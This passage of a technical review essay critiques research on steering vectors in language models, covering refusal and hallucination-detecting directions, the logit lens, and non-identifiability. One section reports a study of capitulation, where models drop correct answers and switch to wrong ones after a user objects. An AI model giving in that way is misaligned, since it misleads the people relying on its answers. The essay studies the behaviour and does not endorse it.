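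The paper's headline figure, a cosine of 0.12 between the detecting direction and the refusal direction, needs more careful interpretation. The paper builds both directions from output words. The detecting direction adds the unembedding vectors of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracts those of confident ones such as "Paris". The refusal direction adds words such as "cannot" and subtracts words such as "Yes". Both directions also add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these three shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

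The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and in Gemma 2-2B it was the same to three decimal places before and after instruction tuning. The overlap in words could also explain this stability, which Galeone and colleagues take as a sign of something general about language models.

The hand-picked detecting direction did give some control. Adding it cut the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Adding a version rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on obvious fakes and from 13% to 60% on subtle ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. There is little evidence that the rotation itself helped, since in a pilot with 20 invented entities, the model refused to answer about 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

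Galeone and colleagues say the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered, and their other results support this. One direction completely controlled whether the model wrapped its JSON output in code fences, but a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to it. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity, although its cosine was only 0.20.

### One direction for many different examples

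A single vector can also fail because different examples need different shifts. Braun tested this in the thesis discussed earlier, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the paired differences pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative activations were better separated along the difference between their means.

The constant $c = \operatorname{tr}(C)/|\delta|^2$ from the section on the difference in means connects this agreement to the best possible shift. If the paired differences are about equally long, their average cosine with $\delta$ is

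$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c}},$$

and adding $\delta$ removes a share $1/(1+c)$ of the squared distance between the members of a pair, which is the square of that cosine. With Henry's median values of $c$, the average cosine would be 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Gemma-2-2B, so even the best constant shift would remove only 23% and 2% of the squared distance.

A constant shift can still steer well despite those low numbers if the pairs differ mostly in topic or wording and those differences don't affect how the later layers produce the behaviour. Agreement depends on the prompts as well as the concept. Braun takes the results as a sign that a line doesn't approximate unreliable behaviours well, but sloppy pairs would produce the same correlation.

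*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* goes further and gives each prompt its own axis, which runs from the prompt's activation to its activation when the prompt also asks for the concept. Any steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The paper hypothesizes that some perpendicular directions help the concept appear while others hinder it, and that the helpful ones vary from prompt to prompt in a way the axis doesn't reveal. It argues that the axis doesn't reveal them because, in a space with more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

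This split is possible for any two vectors, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In Gemma-2B-IT, shrinking the perpendicular part made the concept appear only at larger multipliers, but the text also stayed coherent for longer, so the perpendicular part isn't just noise. If the axis determined how a prompt responds, prompts with similar axes would need similar multipliers. A second experiment compared pairs of prompts and found a correlation of −0.034 between axis similarity and multiplier similarity, which was not significant.

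I find the first result more convincing than the second, because a noisy measure of when the concept first appears would also produce the second result's near-zero correlation. The second result is compatible with Braun's, since one concerns individual prompts and the other concerns averages over datasets. But the paper also cites Bas and Novak (2025), who found that separation did not consistently predict steering, so its value as a predictor remains in dispute.

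### Alignment with the output

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes that a difference in means steers well when the model can already turn the activation into the right word. The paper measures this with the logit lens, which converts the activation at each layer directly into token scores. The lens's accuracy at a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest score.

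Billa tested the measure on 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, similar templates and about 22 items per answer. The best lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 in five models. For continents, lens accuracy was about 70%, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B, but for parity (odd or even), steering raised it by only 0.003. Billa gives parity's lens accuracy as 2% in one place and 27% in another, so it is unclear whether the measure correctly predicted this weak effect. When Billa applied the unembedding matrix to the parity vector, "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens the vector promoted.

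In the same work, a logistic-regression probe on Gemma-2-2B was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering from London towards Paris worked at layer 22, where the lens accuracy was 20%, but not at layer 13, where the lens accuracy was zero.

The correlation of 0.86–0.91 makes the measure look better than it is, because many families had both lens accuracy and effect near zero. Those families raise the correlation but don't help anyone choose between promising concepts. Among families with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was still 0.84–0.93 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. Across five more varied families, such as arithmetic and analogies, it was 0.18 and not significant. Choosing a layer by the lens gave the best layer or one nearly as good for four of those five, but for geography it gave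 a layer with 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

The measure also suits this task unusually well, because all the answers were single tokens and steering near the end of the model is close to adding to the logits directly. Lens accuracy for these facts stayed at zero through the first 70–80% of the layers, yet Im and Li's vectors for broader behaviours worked best at layer 13 of 32. A vector at that depth doesn't need to resemble an output word, because later layers can convert it into one.

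### When the probe is weak

Sometimes a direction doesn't control a concept because it barely reads it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects. They asked trivia questions, pushed back with lines such as "Are you certain about that?", and compared activations just before the model's second reply. To remove the effect of the question, they computed the difference in mean activations between giving in and holding firm within each question. They measured the resulting direction's AUC on held-out questions, with a threshold of 0.70 set before collecting data.

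They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Model | AUC | Change in switched answers, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B the rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, while the other two changes could easily be chance. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction clears the threshold predicts whether the model depends on it. Three models are very few for such a claim, especially as they differ in size and family, and the intervals overlap. The two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by more, about two and a half standard errors. Aamir and Bin Adil did not run the ablation on a fourth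 model, Qwen2.5-14B, which had an AUC of 0.720 and would have been a useful test.

A low AUC also has more than one possible cause. The true direction might carry little information, or the estimate might be noisy, since only 61 to 84 questions in these models produced both outcomes. The direction may also partly encode the type of objection, because each question came with one wording of each type, so its two outcomes always followed different types. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful steering vector either. For the fake entities, the difference in means had an AUC of 1.000 but wasn't useful for steering.

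### Can behaviour identify the vector?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that the effect of steering can never single out one vector. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. For small multipliers, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$. If $v_0$ is a vector with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

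so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect although they point in different directions. If one such $v_0$ exists, there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. The same algebra could explain why reading and control come apart, since a probe can read information along $v_0$ that has no effect on the output.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the same $v_0$ works for every prompt. $J$ changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. $J$ may also have no null vectors, because the model has far more tokens than coordinates, so every direction could affect some logit.

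The paper measures how many directions the activations vary in, not the rank of $J$. Using 200 prompts, it finds about 60 directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so this test would show no variation in more than 95% of the dimensions of any model of this width. A direction in which activations never vary can still change the output when someone pushes along it. The paper acknowledges that it didn't verify the link between the directions in which activations vary and those that affect the output.

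Its other measurements are evidence against a large null space. When the researchers added a random vector perpendicular to $v$ and of the same length, the logits moved 54–105% as far as when they added $v$. If most directions do nothing, the logits should have stayed almost unchanged.

The paper instead emphasises that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. We should expect roughly this result even without a null space. Adding a perpendicular vector of length $|v|$ moves the activation by $|v|$, but replacing $v$ with a random vector moves it by about $\sqrt{2}\,|v|$. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The five ratios for Qwen2.5-3B range from 0.67 to 0.73. The lower ratios for Llama are consistent with $v$ having a stronger effect than a random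 direction.

The tests on generated text support a weaker claim. Adding a random perpendicular vector had little effect on classifier scores for traits such as formality, with average effects mostly below 0.2 standard deviations. Most random directions probably have little to do with formality, even if they change the logits in other ways. In Llama, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 also gave similar scores, which is easier to explain if neither had much effect than if both steered strongly.

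A change in formality doesn't show that the vector is the model's own direction for formality, because many other vectors would have produced a similar change. The logit measurements suggest, however, that different vectors usually don't have exactly the same effect on everything the model does.

### Which explanations fit which failures

The difference in means is often enough to choose between these explanations for a given failure. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference in means changed the model's labels, while the logistic regression direction computed from the same activations mostly didn't. The model was therefore using information at that position, so the likely causes of the failure are the probe's tilt and its shorter shift. With the fake entities, the difference in means read the concept perfectly but steered the wrong way. Neither a weak probe nor the use of a filter as a shift can explain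 that, so the remaining candidates are a confound in the prompts and information that the model doesn't use.

Poor alignment with the output is nearly a special case of unused information, in which the later layers can't use the vector as it stands. Trying the same pairs at other layers can tell the two apart. Billa's city vectors started working at a later layer, whereas vectors for information the model never uses should fail at every layer.

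Ablating a direction should have no effect if the probe is weak or if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. If the probe is weak because of noise, which the split-half check can test, more prompt pairs should help. If the model doesn't use the information, more pairs would make the direction more precise, but ablating it would still have no effect.

Variation between examples can occur alongside any of the other explanations. If it is present, a vector computed for each prompt should work better than a fixed average vector, as it did in Zou and colleagues' experiments on TruthfulQA. Even in those experiments, the fixed vector might also have been confounded or added at the wrong layer. Non-identifiability is compatible with all of these explanations, because it mainly limits what we can conclude when steering succeeds.
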